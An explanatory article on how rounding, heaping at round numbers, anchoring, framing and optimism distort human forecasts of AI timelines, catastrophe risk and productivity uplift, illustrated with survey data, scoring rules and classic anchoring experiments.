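# Rounding, anchoring and optimism in human estimates of AI capability and risk

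## What numbers do people put on AI, and what makes an estimate biased?

People use judgment to estimate AI capability and risk, including how likely a catastrophe is, when machines will match a skilled professional, how long a piece of work takes, and how much faster a tool makes its user. Some of these quantities cannot be measured yet because they lie decades ahead. Others could be measured, but a controlled trial costs far more than a questionnaire. Researchers therefore ask people for estimates through a set procedure called elicitation. The answers are used in forecasts, company safety reports and government planning. Some errors in these answers are regular enough to study. People may favour round figures, move towards numbers they have just seen, or answer differently when a question is reworded.

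### Four kinds of number

Public debate is mostly about the probability of an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

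Other estimates are dates. A month earlier, the same panel had forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's year as 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. People quoting that year can easily leave out its condition, which is that most of the panel will agree at some point before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this only an 80% chance. As a rough estimate, multiplying that 80% by the 50% implied by a median year of 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by then.

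Estimates of how long work takes get less attention. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked 349 technical workers how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers to this question and two related ones fell between 1.4 and 2. A widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon, also depends on durations. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. The accuracy of that figure is limited by how well we know the time a person needs for the tasks.

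An uplift factor measures how much speed or success a person gains from using AI. The median respondent in METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. The median uplift in the value of their work was lower, at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with 2.5 times expected for March 2027. METR expects the speed figure to be higher because AI makes it easy to take on tasks people would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. A gap between a person's speed and value estimates therefore doesn't prove that either is wrong.

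These numbers come from several kinds of people. Some are survey respondents, like the LEAP panel. Others enter tournaments that reward accuracy. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. AI laboratories also survey their own staff. Anthropic employees reported using its model Claude in 60% of their work and a productivity gain of 50%. Such polls can be small; METR counts fewer than 20 respondents for the figures in two of Anthropic's model reports and 130 for a third. Risk analysts consult specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts went through a Delphi process, giving private estimates in repeated rounds with feedback on the group's answers in between. They judged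 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030, with a catastrophe defined as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Some decisions depend on these estimates more directly than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, observes that aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI comes soon, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs assumes that it comes late. Probability estimates can also determine whether a risk counts as tolerable. The trade outlet IDM reports in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, although the article names none of them. Companies' own rules can depend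 on estimates of uplift. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and judged that its model Claude Opus 5 does not cross it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls on developers to estimate systemic risk by "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods, and that analysts often use expert judgment to fill in what evaluations cannot measure.

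### Bias and noise

Estimates can be wrong because of noise or bias, and the two call for different remedies. Noise is scatter. Some people guess high and others low, so their errors tend to cancel. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Suppose two groups of five people, shown below, estimate how many hours a programming task will take, and it turns out to take 10.

| Group | Five estimates (hours) | Average | Average error | Mean squared error |
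| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Leaning | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | −3 | 9.4 |

On average, individuals in the two groups are about equally inaccurate. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the estimates, which is 0 + 8 for the scattered group and 9 + 0.4 for the leaning group. Averaging more people's estimates shrinks only the part due to variance. If each group had 500 estimators with the same habits instead of five, the scattered group's average would settle close to 10 and the leaning group's close to 7. Someone without the stopwatch would probably trust the leaning group more because its members agree.

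Errors also cancel only if people make them independently. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. Asking more people does not remove a mistake they all picked up from the same place, so it works like a bias. The spread of answers doesn't reveal much about bias either. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. A panel that divided can still centre on either a right or a wrong answer.

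An estimate can be biased even if nobody misjudges anything. In a later experiment on developers' productivity, METR (2026) had trouble recruiting because some developers refused to do half of their tasks without AI, even at $50 an hour. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks with the highest expected uplift, and METR thinks its estimate of the uplift is probably a lower bound.

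### Rounding, anchoring, framing and optimism

Rounding means reporting a nearby convenient number, such as 5% or 2050, instead of the value one would give on reflection. It adds noise if people round up about as often as down, and bias if they mostly round one way, as when everybody with a figure between 0.5% and 1% writes 1%. Anchoring happens when a person's estimate shifts towards a number they have already seen or thought of. A framing effect occurs when people answer logically equivalent questions differently because of the wording. Optimistic bias is a systematic error towards the outcome the estimator would like.

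"Optimism" has at least three senses in discussions of AI, because people welcome different outcomes. An optimist about capability expects systems to do more, or to do it sooner, than they will. An optimist about safety underestimates the chance of harm. An optimist about their own productivity overestimates how much an AI tool helped them.

A person can overestimate AI capability without being optimistic about its effects. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If 2030 turns out to be too early, the people who expected it by then will have overestimated capability, but wishful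 thinking would be an unlikely explanation for many of their forecasts.

People seem to be less optimistic about how much AI helps them when they know that others have overestimated it. METR's staff reported the lowest gains in value from AI of any group in its survey. They knew of METR's earlier finding that developers overestimated how much AI sped them up, by 40 percentage points on average. METR weakly favours the view that this knowledge made the staff's answers more accurate, but it also lists overcorrection and a different mix of tasks as possible explanations.

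### Comparing estimates with outcomes

The most direct test for bias is to compare forecasts with what happened. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does this for forecasts of 2025. The median forecaster was about right on AI benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on AI's salience with the public. The same group erred in both directions within a year, so calling a forecaster biased makes little sense without naming the kind of question.

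The error in a forecast of a date or duration is the difference between the forecast and the actual value. Probabilities are harder to check because a single event can't refute a forecast of 10%, so one needs many forecasts. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 40 events, good calibration means that about four of them occur. If ten occur, the frequency is 25% and the forecasts were on average 15 percentage points too low. Good calibration alone is limited evidence of skill, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving every event in a class the average rate for that class.

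The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not has squared errors of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for a score of 0.065. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

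The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare catastrophes. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the sum of squared errors and a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.000001, even though the first forecast puts the risk ten times higher.

Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), make differences between small probabilities easier to see. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. In natural logarithms, the concerned group's estimate is ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 and the sceptical group's is ln(0.0012/0.9988) = −6.72, a gap of 5.34. Moving from 50% to 70% is about as wide in percentage points, but the gap in log-odds is only 0.85. The apparent size of a bias therefore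 depends on the scale, since an error of half a percentage point is trivial in log-odds near 50% but very large near 0.1%.

### Testing estimates that nobody can score yet

Researchers can test for bias without knowing the outcome by randomly giving each half of the respondents a different version of the question. The halves should hold the same views on average, so a gap larger than chance would explain must come from the question. AI Impacts, which runs a recurring survey of AI researchers, distinguishes a fixed-years question (how likely is this milestone by a given year?) from a fixed-probabilities question (by which year does it reach a given probability?). Suppose one half typically gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2050. The other half, asked when the chance reaches 50%, should typically name a year after 2050, so a typical answer of 2045 would be inconsistent with the first half's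 estimate. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, early rounds of the survey found that framing affected answers, so later rounds have kept all the versions.

A random split can also expose anchoring, if one half sees a high number before answering and the other sees a low one. If the two halves give different answers, at least one version of the question is misleading people, but the difference alone does not show which. If both halves make the same error, for instance because everyone hopes that AI will prove safe, their answers will match and the experiment will not reveal the error.

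The remaining test is whether one person's answers contradict each other. The probability of a catastrophe by 2050 cannot exceed its probability by 2100, and an AI catastrophe cannot be likelier than a catastrophe from any cause. METR included similar checks in its survey. A respondent who says they would have produced half the value last month without AI should also say that the same work would have taken two months without it. The group's answers to those two questions differed meaningfully, which surprised METR. It removed 10 of 359 respondents for accumulated anomalies. One anomaly it checked for was answers implying that AI both raised and lowered a person's output. METR concedes that respondents may foresee such checks and adjust their answers, and that consistent perceptions can still be false.

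Researchers can already use randomised questions and consistency checks to look for bias in forecasts about 2100, but they cannot yet compare those forecasts with the outcome. Even in 2100, whether a global catastrophe has happened will be a single outcome, which cannot establish anyone's calibration. The LEAP forecasts quoted above are also conditional on whether AI progress up to 2030 is slow, rapid or something in between, so forecasts for the scenarios that do not occur can never be scored. Researchers can score the same people on questions that resolve sooner, but Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a forecast when the whole cannot be tested. For example, researchers could check one expert estimate inside a larger calculation by running a trial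 that measures how much a novice hacker gains from an AI model, although the final probability would remain unscored.

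## How do forecasters round, and what does rounding cost?

Rounding is easier to detect than most distortions because it shows up in the distribution of answers. If everyone in a large survey reported the value they would give on reflection, 29%, 30% and 31% should be about equally common. In practice, 30% is far more common than 29% or 31%. Researchers call this clustering at round numbers "heaping".

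Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examines the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percentage chance of events such as losing a job or moving to a nursing home. Between 2002 and 2014, interviewers asked 56,497 times about the chance of living to 75 or beyond. The answer was exactly 50% in 22% of responses, 0% or 100% in 20%, and some other multiple of 10 in 39%. Only 1.4% of responses were not multiples of 5.

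People round less near the ends of the probability scale. About half of the respondents rounded less below 25% or above 75% than in between, and only about 5% did the reverse. When respondents were asked for the chance that their medical bills would exceed $8,000 in the coming year, 7% of responses were values such as 2% or 97%. Respondents also used 25% and 75% more often than other numbers ending in 5.

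Forecasting volunteers seem to round less, though they still round. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US government tournament on geopolitical questions. Multiples of 10 accounted for 49% of the forecasts and other multiples of 5 for 25%.

People who forecast dates probably also favour years ending in 0 or 5, but this is only a suspicion, because both of these studies concern percentages. The error would often be small compared with the forecaster's own uncertainty. Rounding to the nearest five years moves an answer by two years at most, while the middle half of the median LEAP expert's forecast for AGI spans 26 years. Rounding matters more for near dates. Someone who in 2026 expects a capability in 2028, but writes 2030, has doubled the expected wait from two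 years to four.

### Working out how a person rounds

An answer of 30% could come from someone who distinguishes 30% from 31%, or from someone who thinks only in tens. One answer can't separate these people, but their other answers can. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari developed a method from this idea in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), and Giustinelli joined them to refine it. The newer version has three steps:

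1. Sort a person's answers by topic (health, personal finances, the economy) and by position on the scale, with 25% to 75% as the centre and the rest as the tails.
2. Within each group, find the finest step for which there is enough evidence. Two answers at that step are enough, and so is one answer backed by a similarly fine one on another topic.
3. Replace each answer with an interval as wide as that step, centred on the answer.

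Suppose a person answers four questions about personal finances with 5%, 30%, 60% and 85%. The tail answers, 5% and 85%, are multiples of five but not of ten, so they are treated as rounded to the nearest 5% and become 2.5–7.5% and 82.5–87.5%. The central answers are both multiples of ten, so 30% becomes 25–35% and 60% becomes 55–65%. The 2010 method did not separate the tails from the centre, so it would have treated all four answers as rounded to the nearest 5%. The answer of 30% would then have become 27.5–32.5%, which is too narrow if the person actually believed 34%.

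Giustinelli and colleagues require more evidence before they assign anyone a fine rounding step, because an interval that is too narrow may exclude the person's belief, while one that is too wide still contains it and is only less precise. The method also assumes that rounding is a lasting habit, which seems roughly right. When the researchers sorted respondents into seven response categories, from no answers at all to unrounded numbers, about 80% were in the same or an adjacent category in the next wave of the survey, usually two years later.

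Analysts who ignore rounding can miss real differences between people's beliefs or exaggerate trivial ones. If two people report their chances of living past 75 to the nearest 25%, beliefs of 40% and 60% are both reported as 50%, while beliefs of 37% and 38% are reported as 25% and 50%.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI survey. If a respondent answers 0% to a question about catastrophe, their actual belief could be as high as 2.5% if they round to the nearest 5%, or 0.5% if they round to the nearest 1%. Inferring how each person rounds takes many answers from them, which a repeated panel such as LEAP could supply more easily than a one-off survey.

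Manski and Molinari suggest that people round to keep communication simple or to convey partial knowledge, but the intervals don't show which reason applies. Someone who rounds for simplicity has a definite number in mind and reports a nearby one, while someone conveying partial knowledge may have no definite number to recover.

### When 50% means "no idea"

Answers of 50% are a particular problem when people have only partial knowledge. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys in which a surprising number of people gave a 50% chance to fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Their two studies traced the excess to open-ended questions, where people supply a number themselves, and it disappeared when respondents had a scale with explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, attribute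 the excess to people using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know.

Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" distort averages most when the event is rare. If 95 people put a risk at 1% and five others write 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 3.45%, more than three times the estimate of everyone who has an opinion. The median is still 1%. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, warns that taking the 50s at face value will bias any aggregate statistic. Deleting them all would also be wrong, because some people do believe the chance is about even.

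One way to tell real estimates from numbers that mean "I don't know" is to ask respondents which they gave. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. A survey of AI risk could cheaply add the same follow-up question.

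### Heaping in surveys of AI risk

Reports of AI surveys usually lead with the median, which is a sensible defence against stray 50s. But heaping makes medians sticky. Suppose nine people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in two successive years, in per cent:

| Respondent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
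| Second year | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 |

Seven of the nine respondents raised their estimates, and the mean rose from 6.3% to 13.7%. The median, which is the fifth-highest answer, was 5% in both years, so a headline giving only the median would show no change. Respondent E may even have believed 4% the first year and 7% the second, and rounded both to 5%.

The same heap can also make a median jump. If E had written 10% in the second year, that one answer would have doubled the median to 10%. Both a stable median and a sudden shift can therefore mislead when the figure is a popular round number. The full set of answers, or at least the quartiles and the number of people who changed their minds, would show what happened.

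Real forecasts of extinction show signs of heaping at much smaller numbers. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, reanalysed the XPT's forecasts of human extinction by 2100 and expressed them as yearly risks. The medians below are converted back to risks over the full 78 years, using 1 − (1 − yearly risk)⁷⁸.

| Cause of extinction | Forecasts | Forecasts of exactly 0 | Zeros from superforecasters | Median of the other forecasts |
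| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 157 | 5 | 5 | 2.2% |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Natural causes, excluding natural pathogens | 159 | 9 | 6 | 0.005% |

The medians for AI and nuclear weapons are powers of ten, and so is the smallest non-zero forecast for AI, which converts to one in 100 billion. These are only summary figures, but they suggest that people who go well below 1% round to powers of ten instead of in steps of five percentage points. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can change an estimate by up to a factor of about three in either direction. The highest forecasts for extinction from nuclear weapons and from natural causes both convert to 50%. Readers can't tell from the number whether those forecasters meant an even chance or "no idea".

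The zeros are odd, because nobody can be certain that AI won't cause human extinction by 2100. Grilo supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low" and leaves the zeros out of the averages. This hardly affects the median but greatly affects the geometric mean, which some analysts prefer for small probabilities. The geometric mean is calculated by multiplying the forecasts together, so a single zero makes it zero.

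### What rounding cost in a large tournament

Rounding a forecast loses useful information only if the finer digits contained any. Friedman and colleagues tested this on geopolitical forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. On average, people answered 76 days before a question closed.

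The researchers calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated the score again. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. If a group's score on a question worsens from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error is 25%. They compared scores question by question because many forecasts of the same event are not independent evidence.

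The bins are based on the language of intelligence reports. The two-bin scheme corresponds to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. The three-bin scheme corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence. Two other schemes have seven bins each. One uses equal widths, and the other follows the US Director of National Intelligence's 2015 guidelines, with narrow bins of about five percentage points at each end. The table gives the mean increase in the Brier score across questions, with the median increase in brackets.

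| | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean Brier score before rounding | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Increase with seven bins, narrow at the ends | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Increase with seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Increase with three bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
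| Increase with two bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Coarse bins hurt everyone, and they hurt the best forecasters most. For ordinary forecasters the loss from seven bins was real but slight.

Superforecasters' percentage losses from rounding look so large partly because their original scores were so close to zero, which is also why the medians are much lower than the means. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that does not happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding into seven equal bins changes the forecast to 7.1% and raises the squared error to 0.0051. The error is almost 13 times as large, but it has grown by only 0.0047.

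Rounding superforecasters' estimates into seven equal bins made their Brier scores 86% worse on average for forecasts between 0% and 14%, compared with 2% worse for forecasts near 50%. Across all forecasters, rounding the same low forecasts made scores 3.4% worse at the mean but 0.5% better at the median. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters were evidently too sure that unlikely events would not happen, so moving their answers away from zero helped. An analyst could make the same correction without rounding, by raising all the low forecasts somewhat while keeping their order, so the improvement should not be credited to vagueness.

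Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could usefully fill, which they took to be the smallest number at which the typical loss from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. For the average superforecaster, that number was 11.3. After allowing for forecasting skill and other traits, an hour of training in probability was associated with about 0.65 more bins, and working in a team with about 0.5 more. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference. Neither did the share of a person's forecasts that avoided multiples of 10, so people who write finer numbers can't necessarily make finer distinctions.

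These findings apply only partly to AI. The forecasters were volunteers, most of their questions closed within months, and the researchers rounded the answers afterwards instead of asking some people to use a coarser scale. Forecasters who predict events in 2100 get no comparable feedback and may have much less useful detail to offer. The narrowest bins also ran from 0% to 5%, so the study does not measure what is lost when someone rounds 0.3% to 1%, a common kind of rounding in estimates of catastrophe.

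### Why scores hide errors in small probabilities

That loss can be calculated. Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster states q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the same whatever the forecaster says, so the expected loss from rounding is (q − p)². Rounding 47% to 50% gives an expected loss of 0.03² = 0.0009. Rounding 0.3% to 1% gives 0.007² = 0.000049, about one-eighteenth as much, although it overstates the risk more than threefold. A regulator who tolerates risks of up to 0.5% would accept the original estimate and reject the rounded one.

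A logarithmic score reverses the order. It penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so lower is again better. The expected cost of stating q instead of p is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| Rounding | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47% to 50% | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |
| 0.3% to 1% | 0.000049 | 0.0034 |
| 0.3% to 0% | 0.000009 | infinite |

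The two scores differ most in the last row. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.3% and wants a whole number does better to write 0% than 1%. Under the logarithmic score, 0% is the worst possible answer. Its penalty is zero if the event doesn't happen but infinite if it does, because −ln(q) grows without limit as q approaches zero. Any nonzero chance of the event therefore makes the expected penalty infinite.

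In the geopolitical tournament, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Friedman and colleagues had to change them to 1% and 99% before they could calculate logarithmic scores, which is one reason they preferred the Brier score. This adjustment is reasonable for questions about the next few months, but in the XPT it would turn seven forecasts of no extinction risk from AI into forecasts of 1%, which is the median of all the others.

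Superforecasters gave most of the XPT's zeros, perhaps because they had learned from Brier scoring that rounding a tiny probability to zero barely hurts their expected score. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the superforecasters may simply have found extinction less plausible than the experts did.

Outcomes are slow to reveal rounding errors in small probabilities. If 100 independent events each have a 0.3% chance, the probability that none of them happens is 74%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 37%. Seeing none of them happen is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower estimate, and forecasts of human extinction can't be tested on 100 such events. Because scoring gives so little protection here, people have to be careful when they state the number, particularly if somebody will later multiply it by other estimates.

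### The dispute over false precision

Many analysts would object that nobody can tell a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 0.4% chance, so the extra digit implies knowledge that forecasters don't have. The objection is older than AI forecasting. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on government intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. The US National Intelligence Council argued similarly in 2007 that precise numbers would imply more rigour than it intended.

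People take extra digits as a sign of care. In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, niplav (2023) imagines a forecaster called Omar who gives North Korea a 24.566% chance of testing a missile, even though events he gives 5% happen at least as often as events he gives 15%. Omar's decimals are noise, and they mislead anyone who assumes he worked hard for them.

Vague language can also mislead. Friedman and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable odds. In a later experiment with 1,202 participants, reported in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that people's readings agreed better with an official scale of meanings when they saw numbers, alone or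 beside the words, than when they saw only words.

A round number such as 10% is less ambiguous than "a fair chance", but a reader still cannot know whether the forecaster means exactly 10% or something between 5% and 15%. The essay *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* proposes that the forecaster give the best guess unrounded and say how far it would probably move with more work, for instance "12%, but with another five hours I'd expect to move by 6 points". The forecaster can test this prediction by doing the five hours of work and seeing how far the number moves.

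The essay also disputes the claim that ordinary forecasters lose nothing when they round. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% causes no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but a small loss is hard to detect in forecasts that were not very accurate before rounding. Losses grow steadily with coarser rounding and with greater skill, which fits a small undetected loss better than a cutoff beyond which finer distinctions carry no information. A forecaster who says 12% may be hesitating between 10% and 15% and leaning towards 10%. That lean is useful information even if nobody could reliably tell 12% events from 13% events.

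This seems right for honest best guesses, but the argument applies to averages over many forecasts and doesn't guarantee that any particular digit is informative. When Friedman and colleagues coarsened ordinary forecasters' lowest answers, those answers improved at the median, which shows that precise numbers can also err in the same direction. Stating resilience separately would tell readers that a forecaster is unsure, but it would not correct a shared tendency to go too close to zero.

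Some respondents have no single best guess, so Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting people answer with either one percentage or a range. An answer of "0.1% to 2%" for the chance of an AI catastrophe gives the analyst more information than an answer of 1% given only because the form required a single number.

### How much precision is useful?

The dispute would be easier to settle if one could measure how much of the precision in a set of forecasts carries information. Bins of equal width lump together very different probabilities near 0% and 100%, so niplav converts each forecast to log-odds, adds a random amount from an interval centred on zero, converts the result back to a probability and calculates the logarithmic score. Repeating this with wider and wider intervals shows how much noise can be added before the average score worsens by 0.01.

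Adding noise avoids two quirks of rounding. Rounding can improve a score by luck if it moves a forecast towards the outcome. Very coarse rounding in log-odds also turns every forecast into 50%, which improves the score of anyone who was doing worse than chance. With noise, the score generally gets worse as the interval widens.

The Good Judgment Project's survey forecasts could be disturbed within an interval 1.50 wide before the damage was noticeable. The interval was 1.32 for PredictionBook, a site where people record personal predictions, 1.28 for the Good Judgment Project's prediction markets and 1.19 for the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts took the least disturbance to damage noticeably, so they were the most precise of the four. niplav calls the units bits, but the calculations appear to use natural logarithms. If so, an interval of 1.2 can move a forecast of 50%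 to anywhere between 35% and 65%, and a forecast of 1% to anywhere between about 0.55% and 1.8%.

Digits finer than this may still be useful. The threshold of 0.01 is arbitrary, as niplav acknowledges, and a stricter one would give narrower intervals. It is also too lenient for rare catastrophes. Rounding every forecast of 0.3% up to 1% worsens the expected logarithmic score by only 0.0034, so the forecasts would count as undamaged even though rounding had more than tripled each risk.

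## What is anchoring, and does expertise protect against it?

Anchoring can move an estimate much further than rounding does. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment, in which a researcher spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

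Researchers often express the strength of the effect as an anchoring index:

(median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the answers moved as far apart as the anchors.

The index measures how far anchors move estimates, not whether they make them less accurate. For *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchors, as a baseline. That group's median estimate for the length of the Mississippi was 800 miles. The median was 300 among people who had first considered whether the river was longer than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who had considered 2,000 miles. This gives an index of 0.62, but the river is about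 2,340 miles long, so the high anchor made the estimates more accurate.

### Anchors that people supply themselves

Anchoring can occur even when nobody mentions a number. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward too little.

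Anchoring may also explain some errors that look like optimism. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a chance of 0.9⁷, or 48%) to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the 50% bet to a 52% chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the probability of a single step and adjust too little. If so, they will overestimate the chance that a plan with many steps succeeds, and underestimate the chance that something fails in a system with many parts, even if they have no stake in the outcome.

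A person's best guess can become an anchor too. When people name a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman tested whether starting from a best guess was partly responsible, using 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. One group named values that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond, which implies odds of 9 to 1 against. A second group saw the first group's median answers and estimated the odds that the truth lay beyond them. Their median estimate was only 3 to 1 against. The truth lay beyond the first group's values 24% of the time rather than 10%, so that group was overconfident. The second group was slightly underconfident, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. People who design surveys about AI must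 also choose whether to ask for a value or a probability.

### Why do anchors work?

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too early. In later versions of this explanation, people stop at the first value they find plausible. Someone who finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible would stop at 25% when adjusting up from 10 and at 45% when adjusting down from 65.

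If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti et al., 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a certain number. Estimates averaged 1,567 km more with high anchors than with low ones. Participants with a time limit spent less than half as long on the task as the others, but the anchors did not affect them significantly more. In another study, people with a seven-second limit answered in 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the rest, and anchoring again did not differ significantly.

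This is strong evidence against slow, one-way adjustment, but not against every kind of adjustment. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which anchoring was stronger when people had to keep something else in mind. That fits the idea that moving away from an anchor takes effort. Röseler and colleagues suggest that people may move back and forth before settling on an answer, so extra time would not necessarily take them further from the anchor.

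A rival explanation is selective recall. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking whether Germany's mean annual temperature is above or below 20°C. In this account, people consider whether it might be 20°C, which brings warm days to mind, and then base their estimate on those memories. The comparison question matters because it prompts people to look for evidence that fits the anchor. But large anchoring effects also occur when researchers state a bound without asking for a comparison. Röseler and colleagues consider the selective-recall model falsified, citing work by Harris and colleagues and by Bahník.

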